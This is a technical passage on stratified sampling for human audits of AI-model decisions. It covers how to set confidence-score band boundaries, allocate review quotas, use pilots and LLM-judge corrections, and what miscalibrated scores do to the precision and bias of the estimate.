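*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives this rule for experiments in which a language model grades every essay and people grade a sample. People should grade more essays in the groups where the model's errors vary most. A group whose grades vary widely needs little human grading if the model predicts those grades well.

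Inside a narrow confidence band, residuals vary almost as much as outcomes do. If scores are calibrated, the correction removes only the part of the working variance that comes from differences between scores. That part is 0.7% of the total when half the cases in band D score 0.82 and half score 0.88. It is a third of the total when a single band holds scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The experiments agree with this calculation. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, a correction fitted to the labels lowered the mean squared error on the preference data by 5% to 38% when there were no score bands. With ten bands, the best possible linear correction would have lowered it by only 1.00% to 5.27% across all the datasets, assuming the ideal strength of the correction in each band was known. A fitted correction changed the error by between −2.5% and +0.5%, and never lowered it on the preference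 data. Fogliato and colleagues also found that corrected and uncorrected estimates performed about equally well once the sample was stratified.

Correction is more useful when the bands are wide. Banding protects a corrected estimate when the scores are wrong by different amounts in different bands. For example, if scores are accurate in band A but overstate accuracy by ten points in band D, the average residual is 0 in A and 10 points in D. A random draw that ignores the bands then gives an estimate that depends on how many cases it happens to take from D.

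Mozer and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 810 combinations of budget, bias and prediction quality. Proportional quotas reduced the variance when the average residual differed between groups. Neyman quotas reduced it when the spread of the residuals differed, especially at small budgets. When neither differed, stratifying lost almost no precision. The Neyman quotas used the true residual spreads, so their gains are an upper bound. The simulated outcomes were normally distributed grades, not rare errors.

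Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many reviews unequal sampling rates can save after such a correction. The calculation assumes two groups of cases in which human ratings vary equally, but a language model predicts the ratings better in one group. If the model explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, unequal rates save up to 12.9% of the reviews. If it explains 60% and 30%, they save barely 2%.

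The savings are small because the allocation rule uses the square root of the residual variance. In the second case, the residual variances are 40% and 70% of the total variance, so the standard deviations differ by a factor of only 1.3. Poorly chosen unequal rates can require many more reviews than a single rate. In another of Kim's examples, the best plan needs 94 reviews and a single rate for both groups needs about 101, while a plan that samples the well-predicted group more heavily needs 195. Unequal review across confidence bands could save more than these figures suggest, because the outcomes themselves vary more in some bands than in others.

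Reviewers can instead measure how often a judge model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The judge then checks many cases, and the auditor corrects its acceptance rate with the formula that Amazon uses for its defect classifier. Choi and colleagues calculated that this would need fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of audited model and judge on MMLU-Pro, and for none on the exam with images.

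The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, needed about 31% fewer labels than a plain audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a plain audit. When most answers are right, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, which gives little information about the error rate. The calculation also favours the judge, because it ignores the work of finding enough wrong answers to test it on.

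### What a pilot added

A pilot takes labels away from the main sample, so it has to improve the quotas enough to make up for the loss. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* tests this on the 19 question-answering systems with 250 labels each, including 50 for a proportional pilot. The remaining labels were divided among the bands according to band size, the scores or the pilot results. The pilot-based rule used the square root of each band's estimated residual standard deviation, which makes the quotas less extreme.

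The result depends on how the pilot labels enter the estimate. The paper tests three ways of combining them with the later labels:

- **Completion** is the estimator of Choi and colleagues, which gives each pilot case the weight of a single case.
- **Composite** gives the pilot a weight fixed in advance, chosen so that the estimate equals the ordinary stratified estimate when the quotas are proportional.
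- **Pooling** averages all of a band's labels, which is biased when the pilot results determine the quotas.

With proportional quotas, completion had about 19% more mean squared error than an audit without a pilot, while composite and pooling lost no precision. With pilot-based quotas, pooling beat the proportional audit for 14 of the 19 systems, composite for one and completion for none. Pooling did best despite a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points.

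When both used pooling, score-based quotas that ignored the pilot results did better than pilot-based ones for every system. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than either, with less error than the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems and a median reduction of 7.4%. On the preference data, the same average helped in only one of eight settings, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of data.

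Confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. With the averaged quotas, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 88% to 94% of simulated audits, depending on the system. With purely pilot-based quotas and pooling, the range was 75% to 91%. Bias accounts for part of the shortfall, but even with the unbiased composite estimator, the intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, mainly because the estimated variance was often far too small.

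### Choosing cases one by one

Some methods give each case its own chance of review, higher when the model's score suggests more uncertainty, and weight each reviewed case by the reciprocal of that chance. Bands are a coarse version of this, so individual chances might seem better.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* tests RobustASI, which gives items unequal chances of review. RobustASI had less error than the same procedure with equal chances for 18 of the 19 systems, but it had less error than proportional quotas in ten score bands for only four. ASI, a simpler related method, had less error than the quotas for seven. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded its budget in about 48% of runs.

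Liu and colleagues got a similar result with an older method that weights individual cases. It did not beat simple random sampling on any of their four benchmarks, with either of two uncertainty measures. They attribute this to the weights. If the smaller model is confident in an answer that the audited model gets wrong, the case is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is. Within a band, every sampled case has the same weight, so one such case has less effect.

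### Better averages, worse rankings

Organisations often audit several models to choose the best one, but more precise estimates for each model don't guarantee a better choice. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, score-based quotas lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. Yet with 250 labels per system, simulated comparisons picked the best system 97.21% of the time with score-based quotas and 99.07% with proportional quotas.

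| Labels per system | Proportional quotas | Score-based quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.10% | 14.21% |
| 250 | 0.93% | 2.79% |
| 350 | 0.16% | 0.74% |

A ranking depends on the differences between estimates. For two systems j and k,

Var(p̂_j − p̂_k) = Var(p̂_j) + Var(p̂_k) − 2 Cov(p̂_j, p̂_k).

The covariance is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. This happens when reviewers check the same questions for both systems, because a sample of hard questions makes both look worse than they are. Part of the error then cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

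The experiment drew the questions for all systems from one shuffled list, which encouraged overlap in the questions reviewed, but score-based quotas reduced that overlap. The lower covariance between systems' estimates accounts for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of their differences. For the best system and its two closest rivals, the increase came mostly from larger variances in the individual estimates. Three of the systems with more precise estimates could be far down the ranking, where extra precision doesn't help pick the winner.

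With separate random samples for each system, score-based quotas ordered the average pair of systems slightly better but still picked the best system less often. The averaged pilot and score-based quotas picked the best system 99.40% of the time, but identified the top three slightly less often than proportional quotas did.

The same formula applies when an organisation audits an old and a new version of a model on the same cases. If the versions score cases differently, separate score-based quotas will select different cases for review and lose some of the covariance. Reviewing both versions' decisions on one shared sample preserves the covariance, but the quotas then can't be the best ones for each version.

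## Where should the boundaries between bands lie, and how many bands should there be?

Boundaries fixed before the reviews give an unbiased stratified estimate wherever they lie, so their position affects only precision. With Neyman quotas the variance is (Σ W_h S_h)²/n, so the best boundaries for a given number of bands are those that minimize Σ W_h S_h.

In the worked example this sum is 0.1244, and band A contributes 0.0423 of it. Suppose band A mixes two kinds of case: the 50,000 with the highest scores are wrong 0.2% of the time, and the other 10,000 are wrong 2% of the time. The band still contains 300 errors. Splitting it into these two groups replaces 0.0423 with 0.0223 + 0.0140 = 0.0363. The sum falls to 0.1185, which reduces the variance by 9% with the same 1,000 reviews.

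The organisation can get this gain without a fifth band by raising the boundary between A and B until the 10,000 cases fall into B. Those cases have the same error rate as band B, so the four new bands have the same sum as the five.

Splitting a band never raises the sum. The curve √(p(1 − p)) bends downwards everywhere, so the size-weighted average of the two parts' standard deviations can't exceed the standard deviation of the whole band, and equals it only when both parts have the same error rate. This holds when the organisation knows the standard deviations and can give every part its proper quota, which gets harder as the number of bands grows.

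With proportional quotas, the variance is Σ W_h S_h²/n, and the same split of band A lowers it by only 0.1%. Nearly all the benefit of splitting the top band comes from sampling its two parts at different rates.

### The square-root rule

Around 1950, Tore Dalenius worked out equations for the best boundaries under Neyman allocation. According to Horgan (2006), in *Stratification of Skewed Populations*, Dalenius called them troublesome to solve, and statisticians have since proposed a series of approximations. The best known comes from a 1959 paper by Dalenius and Joseph Hodges.

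1. Sort the cases into many narrow classes of equal width and count the cases in each.
2. Take the square root of each count and keep a running total.
3. Divide the final total by the number of bands wanted, and put the boundaries where the running total is closest to one, two, three and so on of these equal steps.

The table applies the rule to the worked example, with classes 0.01 wide and scores spread evenly within each of the original bands.

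| Scores | Number of classes | Cases per class | Square root | Running total at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 10 | 500 | 22.4 | 223.6 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 5 | 2,000 | 44.7 | 447.2 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 4 | 6,250 | 79.1 | 763.4 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 1 | 60,000 | 244.9 | 1,008.4 |

For four bands, each step is 1,008.4/4 = 252.1, so the boundaries belong near running totals of 252, 504 and 756. The closest class edges are at scores of 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99, where the running totals are 268, 526 and 763. The rule therefore gives boundaries at these scores, which are close to the ones in the example.

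The square root comes from an approximation. If a narrow band has width k and its values are spread evenly, its standard deviation is k/√12. Its weight is about fk, where f is the frequency of cases there. The band therefore adds about fk²/√12, or (√f × k)²/√12, to the sum. The values of √f × k have roughly the same total wherever the boundaries lie, and the sum of squares of numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal.

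The boundaries depend on how finely the user divides the histogram. *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule* points out that no theory gives the best number of classes, but that the choice may not matter much in practice because the variance is usually flat around its minimum.

Tied scores make the problem worse. Suppose 50,000 of band A's cases score exactly 1 and the other 10,000 are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1. The top boundary is at 0.99 with classes 0.01 wide, 0.981 with classes 0.001 wide, and 0.977 with classes 0.0001 wide. Dividing spread-out cases among more classes raises the sum of the square roots of the class counts, but tied cases always stay in one class. A finer histogram therefore gives the spike at 1 less influence on the boundary, even though the spike holds half of all the decisions.

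### Banding on a score while measuring errors

Dalenius and Hodges assumed that a survey groups cases into bands by the quantity it measures. For example, it might group firms by turnover to estimate total turnover. A very narrow band then has almost no spread in that quantity. An audit groups cases by score but measures errors. If every decision in a band scores exactly 0.90 and the scores are calibrated, the band has no width, but its outcomes still have a standard deviation of 0.30.

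Dalenius and Margaret Gurney took up banding on a related variable in 1951, and Singh and Sukhatme published approximate rules for it in 1969. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the exact condition is short. Let e be the chance that a case on the boundary is wrong. Moving a few such cases into band h raises W_h S_h in proportion to (p_h + e − 2p_h e)/S_h. At the best boundary between bands h and h + 1, the two sides must balance:

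(p_h + e − 2p_h e)/S_h = (p_{h+1} + e − 2p_{h+1} e)/S_{h+1}.

In the split of band A, a case with a 2% chance of being wrong has a penalty of 0.35 in band A and 0.28 in band B, so it belongs in B.

An approximate rule avoids solving these equations. At each score, the outcome has mean c and variance v, which change along the scale at rates c′ and v′, and the scores have density f. A narrow band of width k adds about fk³(v′² + 4vc′²)/(96v^{3/2}) to Σ W_h S_h, compared with infinitely narrow bands. The total excess is smallest when every band contributes equally, so the boundaries should lie at equal steps of the cumulative cube root of f(v′² + 4vc′²)/v^{3/2}.

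For an audit banded by the predicted error rate e, the average is e and the variance is e(1 − e). The bracket then equals (1 − 2e)² + 4e(1 − e), which is exactly 1. What remains is a rule that is easy to compute: make equal steps of the cumulative value of

∛f / √(e(1 − e)).

The denominator is close to zero for the highest scores, so this rule places the boundaries closer together near the top of the scale. If predicted error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the square-root rule would put three boundaries at 5%, 10% and 15%, while the rule for errors would put them at about 1.3%, 5.3% and 11.6%.

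The best boundaries are different again under proportional quotas. Fogliato and colleagues proved that, in this case, k-means clustering on each case's true chance of error gives the best bands. K-means groups numbers so that they lie as close as possible to their group's average. The true chances are unknown, so in practice the clustering uses predictions. In the researchers' tests on image classifiers, grouping by predicted correctness generally gave more precise estimates than grouping by the classifier's internal representation of the images. Under proportional quotas, predictions from a more accurate second model gave even more precise estimates on every task.

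The next table compares six ways of drawing four bands in a version of the worked example where the scores are calibrated and spread evenly within each original band. All six plans use Neyman quotas with the true standard deviations. The last column shows how far each plan's variance exceeds what infinitely many bands would achieve.

| Boundaries drawn by | Boundaries | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|
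| Equal width | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 21% |
| Equal counts | 0.966, 0.992, 0.996 | 7% |
| K-means on the predicted error rate | 0.877, 0.938, 0.978 | 7% |
| The worked example | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 6% |
| Square-root rule | 0.91, 0.96, 0.99 | 6% |
| Rule for errors | 0.943, 0.986, 0.997 | 4% |

A random draw without bands has an excess of 58%, so any of these plans captures most of the available gain. Equal-width bands do badly because 85% of the cases fall in the top band. The other five plans are within three points of one another despite quite different boundaries, which agrees with the remark that the variance is flat around its minimum.

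The rule for errors beats the worked example's bands by less than two points, but it is riskier. Its top band, from 0.997 to 1, holds 18,000 cases with a predicted error rate of 0.15% and gets only 54 reviews. If 1% of those cases were wrong, the variance of the overall estimate would be about 30% higher than planned. With the worked example's wider top band, the same surprise would raise the variance by about 17%.

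A computer can also try every placement instead of relying on the approximations. There are only 969 ways to place three boundaries among 20 score classes, and about 1.3 million among 200. A program can estimate each class's error rate from past audits or from the scores, compute Σ W_h S_h for every placement and keep the one with the smallest sum. The result is only as good as the estimates, so a difference of one or two per cent between placements isn't a reason to prefer one.

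### What the benchmark comparison found

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of drawing five bands, using the same simulated audits they used to test quotas guessed from a smaller model. Their score was the scatter among ten answers from the smaller model. The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of its value for a random draw without bands.

| Bands drawn by | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels | 800 labels | Average |
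|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 89.9 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| K-means | 87.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| Equal counts | 86.1 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Zero-scatter band first | 85.7 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

Liu and colleagues adopted the last method, which puts the questions on which all ten answers agreed in a band of their own. They say it performed best because it isolates a group whose outcomes barely vary. They attribute the poor performance of equal-width bands to the many questions that fall into the band near zero scatter.

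The evidence for this ranking is weak. Each figure has about three points of simulation noise, and the averages still have a point or more. The adopted method's lead over equal counts comes entirely from the column for 100 labels. Without that column, equal counts average 84.0 and the adopted method 84.4. With 400 labels, the adopted method was the worst of the four. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one pair of models, and its quotas stayed close to proportional, so it provides little evidence about boundaries for strongly unequal quotas.

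Equal-width bands had the highest average in this experiment and the highest variance in the calculation above. Both results occur because confidence scores cluster at one end of the scale.

### The number of bands

When the standard deviations are known, the gain from extra bands shrinks quickly. In the calibrated version of the worked example, with boundaries set by the rule for errors, the variance exceeds that of infinitely narrow bands by 58% with one band, 14% with two, 4% with four and 1% with eight. Each doubling of the number of bands removes roughly 70% to 75% of the remaining excess.

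Liu and colleagues tried different numbers of bands on their benchmark. The average error was 88.5% of the error from a random draw with two bands, 85.8% with three, 83.7% with five and 85.5% with eight. They attribute the rise at eight bands to having too few labels in each band for reliable estimation.

That explanation is plausible for a budget of 50 labels, which leaves about six per band. It can't account for the result with 800 labels. Each of the eight bands then had about a hundred labels, yet eight bands still did slightly worse than five (83.7% against 82.5%). Splitting bands doesn't raise the variance when quotas are proportional, apart from rounding. So the difference between five and eight bands is probably mostly noise, while the disadvantage of two bands is larger and matches the calculation.

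*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* gives firmer evidence because it computes the error of each proportional plan exactly, from the complete set of human judgements. It compares two, five and ten equal-count bands when people label 5% of the cases, which means 50 labels for each of the 19 question-answering systems. Going from two bands to five lowered the error by a median of about 13%, and going to ten lowered it by a further 4%. Ten bands beat five for all 19 systems, even with only five labels in each of the ten bands.

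On the preference data, ten bands did better than five in four of the eight settings and worse in the other four. The clearest losses for ten bands came on HelpSteer3, where using ten bands in each of four task groups divided 100 labels among 40 bands, and 30 of those bands got only the minimum of two labels. When Qwen supplied the scores, the error with ten bands per group was 64.0% of the error without score bands, compared with 62.3% for five bands per group.

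The minimum quotas explain this loss. Once 30 bands are at the minimum, small bands get more labels than their size warrants, which leaves fewer for the large ones. The loss was about 3%, so having a few too many bands did little harm even in that case.

The minimum of two reviews per band also limits the number of bands, since H bands need at least 2H reviews. An audit with a pilot needs 4H, because the pilot and the later round must each meet the minimum. With ten bands and 50 reviews, the pilot would therefore use at least 20 reviews, or 40% of the total. An organisation that wants a pilot should use fewer bands than one that sets its quotas from the scores or from earlier audits.

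The same applies to an audit that fits a separate correction to the scores in each band. With ten bands per group and 5% of cases labelled, such corrections multiplied the error on the preference data by 1.3 to 2.1, because two or three labels are too few to determine how strong a correction should be. With five bands and a quarter of the cases labelled, three methods that fit one correction to a whole group changed the error by −2.1% to +3.0%. Group-wide corrections help a good deal when there are no bands, so the five bands evidently already captured nearly all the information in the scores.

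### Tied scores, thin bands and routing cutoffs

Models often give many decisions the same top score. A score boundary can't separate tied cases, so if 50,000 of 100,000 decisions score exactly 1, the top band has at least 50,000 cases. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* instead sorts the cases and cuts the list into equal-count bands, which can split a group of ties. With ten such bands, five would contain only decisions scored 1. Their error rates would differ only by chance, so the audit would gain nothing from having five of them instead of one.

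Cases with the same confidence score are better placed in a band of their own. Dividing that band further requires a second source of information, such as another model's score or the type of decision.

Bands can also be too thin, in which case an organisation can merge them with their neighbours, as Choi and colleagues did. The effect on the variance depends on which bands it merges. In the worked example, merging C and D raises the variance by 2.6%, merging B and C by 6.6%, and merging A and B by 7.8%. Merging the bands with the fewest cases raises the variance least here, and those bands are also the most likely to be too thin.

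The boundary rules ignore the correction for sampling without replacement. This is reasonable when people review 1% to 3% of each band, but not when the budget would cover most of a small band. Business surveys commonly put the few very large firms in a band of their own and survey every one. An auditor can likewise review every case in a small group of very doubtful decisions and apply the boundary rules to the rest.

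Organisations usually already have cutoffs for routing cases. Those cutoffs reflect how much risk the organisation accepts or how many reviewers it has, so they may make poor audit bands. Suppose the system in the example also flags accepted decisions below some score for a later check, which creates two bands. If that score is 0.90, the audit has 31% more variance than with all four bands. The increase is 18% at 0.99 and 10% at 0.95.

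A routing cutoff is still a useful boundary when the organisation wants to evaluate it. If the organisation is considering raising its cutoff from 0.80 to 0.85, a boundary at 0.85 lets the audit estimate how many errors the change would remove. A boundary is also useful where cases start being handled differently, for example if a different model decides cases above a certain score, because the error rate may jump there. The audit can add these boundaries to the ones chosen for precision.

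### Fixing the boundaries before the outcomes

The proof that the stratified estimate is unbiased assumes that the band weights are constants and that the reviews in each band are a random sample of that band. The organisation can look at all the scores before it draws the boundaries, because scoring requires no reviews, and it can also use the outcomes of last year's audit. It should not move the boundaries in response to what this year's reviewers find.

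An auditor might compute the error rate under two sets of boundaries and report the lower figure. That figure would be too low on average, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

An auditor can also bias the estimate unintentionally. Suppose reviewers have completed the Neyman quotas in the worked example, and the auditor then merges bands A and B because so few errors turned up in A. The merged sample has 340 cases from A and 281 from B, so nearly half of it comes from B, which holds 29% of the merged band's cases. The expected error rate in the merged sample is 1.18%, while the band's true rate is 0.94%. On average, this raises the overall estimate by half a standard error, from 2.6% to 2.8%.

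The auditor can avoid this bias by weighting each reviewed case by the reciprocal of its actual selection probability, whatever bands the report uses to present the results. A simpler way is to keep the original bands for the overall estimate.

### The limit of ever narrower bands

If bands become so narrow that each contains a single case, quotas turn into individual chances of review. Let π_i be the chance for case i, and let v_i be the variance of its outcome given its score, which is e_i(1 − e_i) when e_i is its true chance of error. The part of the variance that depends on these chances is Σ v_i/π_i divided by N², and the chances must add up to n. This is the problem that Neyman allocation solves, with one case per band, so the solution has the same form:

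π_i = n √v_i / Σ √v_j.

A case's chance of review is proportional to the square root of its expected error variance. In the calibrated version of the worked example, that chance is 0.25% for a decision scored 0.999, 0.79% at 0.99, 2.4% at 0.90 and 3.2% at 0.80.

The formula assumes that the auditor corrects the estimate with the predictions, weighting each residual by 1/π_i. Without the correction, e_i, the expected square of the outcome, replaces v_i. When errors are rare, e_i and v_i are almost equal.

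*Stratification by Size Revisited* credits survey statistics papers from 1983 and 1984 with studying bands as a way of approximating the best individual selection probabilities. A banded plan gives every case in a band the same chance of selection, so the probabilities change in steps instead of varying smoothly. In the example, eight bands are enough to bring the variance within about 1% of what the best individual probabilities would give.

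glide-py's *Samplers*, the documentation of a software library that picks cases for human labelling, gives the same square-root rule and two warnings. A case with a predicted variance of zero can never be selected, and in an audit that includes every decision with a score of exactly 1. The number of reviews is also random, because the program draws each case independently. A plan for 1,000 reviews would usually produce between about 940 and 1,060. The program can go through the cases in shuffled order and stop when the budget runs out.

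Other versions of the method use a different measure of uncertainty. Active statistical inference, introduced by Zrnic and Candès (2024), gives uncertain cases a higher chance of being labelled. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) describe this chance, for yes-or-no outcomes, as proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. For accepted decisions, that is proportional to the predicted error rate e, not its square root.

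This difference adds a lot of variance when errors are rare. Putting π_i = n e_i/Σ e_j into the variance gives the average of e times the average of 1 − e, divided by n. If the predictions are right, this equals p(1 − p)/n, where p is now the overall error rate, the same variance as a random draw that ignores the scores. The rule samples doubtful cases so heavily that the added variance from the confident ones cancels the gain. In the example, its variance is 58% higher than the square-root rule's.

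Ma and Candès object to the linear rule on similar grounds. They note that it can be suboptimal where very small or very large uncertainties need separate treatment, and that it is brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy. Their method, OPAL, represents the chance of labelling as a smooth curve over the uncertainty score. It estimates from some initial labels how much each case contributes to the variance, then finds the curve that gives the smallest variance within the budget. The optimisation is convex, so a solver can reliably find the best curve in that family.

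OPAL can also estimate quantities other than an average. In one test, Ma and Candès used chest X-rays and a pre-trained classifier to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below 40. With labels for 10% to 20% of the patients, OPAL matched the precision of nearly three times as many randomly drawn labels and did better than the linear rule throughout that range. The nearly threefold gain combines the effects of using the classifier's predictions in the estimate and sampling unevenly.

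*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* tested whether giving each case its own chance of selection helps an audit that already has good bands. It kept the quota of each of its ten bands but sampled uncertain cases more heavily within them, using weights that keep the estimate unbiased. Under proportional quotas, the mean squared error was 0.95 to 1.01 times that of equal chances within bands for the question-answering systems, and 0.99 to 1.02 times for the preference data. With score-based quotas, the ratio ranged from 0.93 to 1.76, so the estimates improved slightly for some systems and became much worse for at least one.

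## What happens when the confidence scores are miscalibrated?

An organisation can use confidence scores to sort cases into bands, set the band boundaries and guess how much outcomes vary within each band. Miscalibrated scores can make all three worse. But if reviewers check a random sample from every band, the estimate stays unbiased and only its variance increases.

### Lost precision and bias

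Bad scores make single audits miss by more, in both directions, and a larger review budget can make up for that.

Miscalibrated scores can also leave a band with no reviews. Suppose band A in the worked example has an actual error rate of 3% instead of 0.5%, which raises the overall error rate to 4.1%, but every case in the band scores exactly 1. Score-based allocation gives band A no reviews, and the organisation takes the band's error rate to be zero.

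All 1,000 reviews go to bands B, C and D, and the estimate averages 2.3%, 1.8 points too low. A larger budget doesn't reduce this bias, because none of it goes to band A. The standard error is only 0.26 points, less than half that of the best quotas when all four bands get reviews. The audit therefore looks unusually precise, even though its average estimate is about seven standard errors below the true value.

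### The variance under wrong guesses

The organisation sets its quotas from S̃_h, the guessed standard deviation of band h, but the outcomes in that band have true standard deviation S_h.

1. The quotas are n_h = n W_h S̃_h / Σ W_k S̃_k.
2. Band h adds W_h² S_h²/n_h to the variance. With the quota from step 1, this is (W_h S_h²/S̃_h) × (Σ W_k S̃_k)/n.
3. Adding up the bands gives

Var(p̂) = (Σ W_h S̃_h)(Σ W_h S_h²/S̃_h)/n.

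If every guess is right, both sums equal Σ W_h S_h and the formula gives the Neyman minimum. If all the guesses are the same number, that number cancels and the formula gives the variance under proportional allocation.

If the organisation uses the quotas from the worked example (340, 281, 218 and 161) but 3% of band A's outputs are wrong, the variance is 9% higher than under proportional allocation. It is 21% higher than under the best quotas for the true error rates, which would give band A 555 reviews. A random draw that ignores the bands would also have slightly lower variance than the worked example's quotas.

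If the scores had implied an error rate of 0.1% in band A, the band would have received 188 reviews. The variance would be 70% higher than under proportional allocation, so the 1,000 reviews would give about as much precision as 590 allocated proportionally.

The table shows other guesses for band A when its true error rate is 3% and the guesses for the other bands are right.

| Guessed error rate in band A | Quota for band A | Standard error (points) | Variance relative to the best quotas | Variance relative to proportional |
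|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 68 | 1.27 | 4.73 | 4.27 |
| 0.1% | 188 | 0.80 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.5% | 340 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| 3% (right) | 555 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5.5% | 625 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 18% | 737 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 785 | 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

### Low guesses and high guesses

When only one guess is wrong, the formula simplifies. Let k be the true standard deviation of that band divided by the guess, and let q be the band's share of the reviews under the best quotas. The variance then exceeds the minimum by the fraction

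q(1 − q)(k − 1)²/k.

Replacing k with 1/k leaves this unchanged, so guessing a standard deviation three times too low adds exactly as much variance as guessing it three times too high. The same is nearly true of error rates when errors are rare. In the table, a guess of 0.5% is six times too low and adds 21% to the variance, while a guess of 18% is six times too high and adds 17%.

Guessing a band's error rate too low increases the variance of the audit estimate far more than guessing too high by the same number of percentage points. If the true rate is 3%, guesses of 0.5% and 5.5% are both off by 2.5 points, but the high guess adds only 2% to the variance.

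High guesses are also limited because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome can't exceed 0.5, so no high guess for band A adds more than 31%. Low guesses have no such limit, and overconfident scores produce low guesses when most decisions are right.

When several guesses are wrong, the loss of precision depends on how unevenly wrong they are. If the scores understate every band's standard deviation by the same factor, the quotas don't change. If the largest ratio of true to guessed standard deviation is R times the smallest, the variance exceeds the minimum by at most a fraction (R − 1)²/(4R). This limit is 12.5% for R = 2, which for rare errors corresponds to implied error rates as low as a quarter of the true rate in some bands and correct in others. For R = 10, where implied error rates can be as low as a hundredth of the true rate, the variance can be three times the minimum.

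### A top band that looked safe

The largest loss from score-based quotas in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* was a 71.7% rise in mean squared error. It came from a top band whose quota fell from 25 labels to five because its scores were close to 1, although 23% of its answers were bad.

Each band held 100 answers. With the correction for sampling without replacement, the top band's contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/n_h − 1/100. Cutting that band from 25 labels to five raised this factor from 0.03 to 0.19, more than sixfold. Moving the 20 labels to other bands did not reduce their variance contributions enough to offset the increase.

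A quota of five also makes the estimated margin of error unreliable. In about 26% of audits, all five sampled answers would be good, and the band would seem to add no variance. With 100 labels for the whole system, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 85.53% of the time, even though the quotas were fixed in advance.

The second-largest loss, 51.3%, also came from a system that reranked its candidate answers, and no other system lost more than 9.2%. This may be because reranking favours answers that an automatic checker scores highly, including bad ones with mistakenly high scores, but the paper doesn't test this. If this explanation is right, decisions that a model accepts because of their high scores could have a similar problem.

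### Sharpening and softening the scores

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* also deliberately sharpened and softened the scores. Sharpening moves each predicted probability away from the middle, and softening moves it toward the middle. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sharpening in this experiment squares the odds, which turns 0.8 into 0.941, and the softening takes their square root, which turns 0.8 into 0.667.

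The bands, human verdicts, budget and estimator stayed the same, so the altered scores affected only the quotas. The table shows how often each change helped across 27 settings (the 19 question-answering systems and eight settings with preference data).

| Change to the scores | Lower mean squared error | Quotas closer to proportional | Lower calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened | 1 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
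| Softened | 20 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 20 of 27 |

Sharpening the scores raised the error in 26 of the 27 settings. This fits the variance formula, because sharper scores lower the guesses by the largest proportion in the bands that already look safest.

Softening usually helped, but the experiment can't show whether it did so by making the scores more accurate or by moving the quotas closer to proportional ones, because both happened in most settings. In one preference setting, the mean squared error fell even though the calibration error rose, so better calibration can't be the whole explanation. The 27 settings also share much of their data, so they are not independent tests.

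Softening scores that are already roughly right can increase the variance. In the worked example, suppose every case has the average score of its band (0.995, 0.97, 0.925 or 0.85). Score-based quotas then give a variance 1% above the minimum. Softening the scores gives quotas of 493, 295, 137 and 75 and a variance 19% above the minimum. Sharpening them gives quotas of 110, 282, 295 and 313 and a variance 57% above the minimum, which is worse than the 50% from proportional allocation.

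### Distorted boundaries

Miscalibrated scores can also put cases in the wrong bands. What happens depends on whether the distortion changes the order of the cases.

Sharpening the scores doesn't change the order of the cases. If the organisation divides the ranked list into bands at fixed counts, every case stays in its band, though the quotas may still be wrong.

With fixed cutoffs, sharpening the scores moves cases between bands. Suppose the scores in the worked example start out spread evenly within each band and are then all sharpened as in the experiment. Any case that used to score above about 0.909 now scores above 0.99. Band A grows from 60,000 cases to about 93,300, taking in all of band B and most of C, while band D ends up empty. If each case keeps the error rate of its old band, the variance is 28% higher than before, even with the best quotas for the new bands.

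Sharpening also changes which decisions the system accepts. A cutoff of 0.80 would now let through cases that used to score as low as 0.67. These cases would add errors to the accepted decisions, and the audit would measure a different population from the year before.

Stretching or squeezing the scores also moves the boundaries set by the square-root rule, because the rule depends on how many cases fall in each class of equal width. Overconfidence often squeezes scores together. Liu and colleagues found that it pushed one common measure of a language model's uncertainty into a narrow range near zero, which left little information for choosing cases to label.

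A distortion that changes how cases are ranked is worse, because no choice of cutoffs can undo it. Suppose 2,500 cases from band D, 20% of them wrong, get scores in band A's range, and 2,500 cases from band A get scores in band D's range. Only 5% of all cases are then in the wrong band, but band A's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.3% and band D's falls from 20% to 10%.

The best quotas for these mixed bands give a variance 37% above the original minimum. The swap therefore removes more than half of the precision that the original bands gained over a random draw. If the organisation doesn't know about the swap and keeps its old quotas, the variance is 48% above that minimum.

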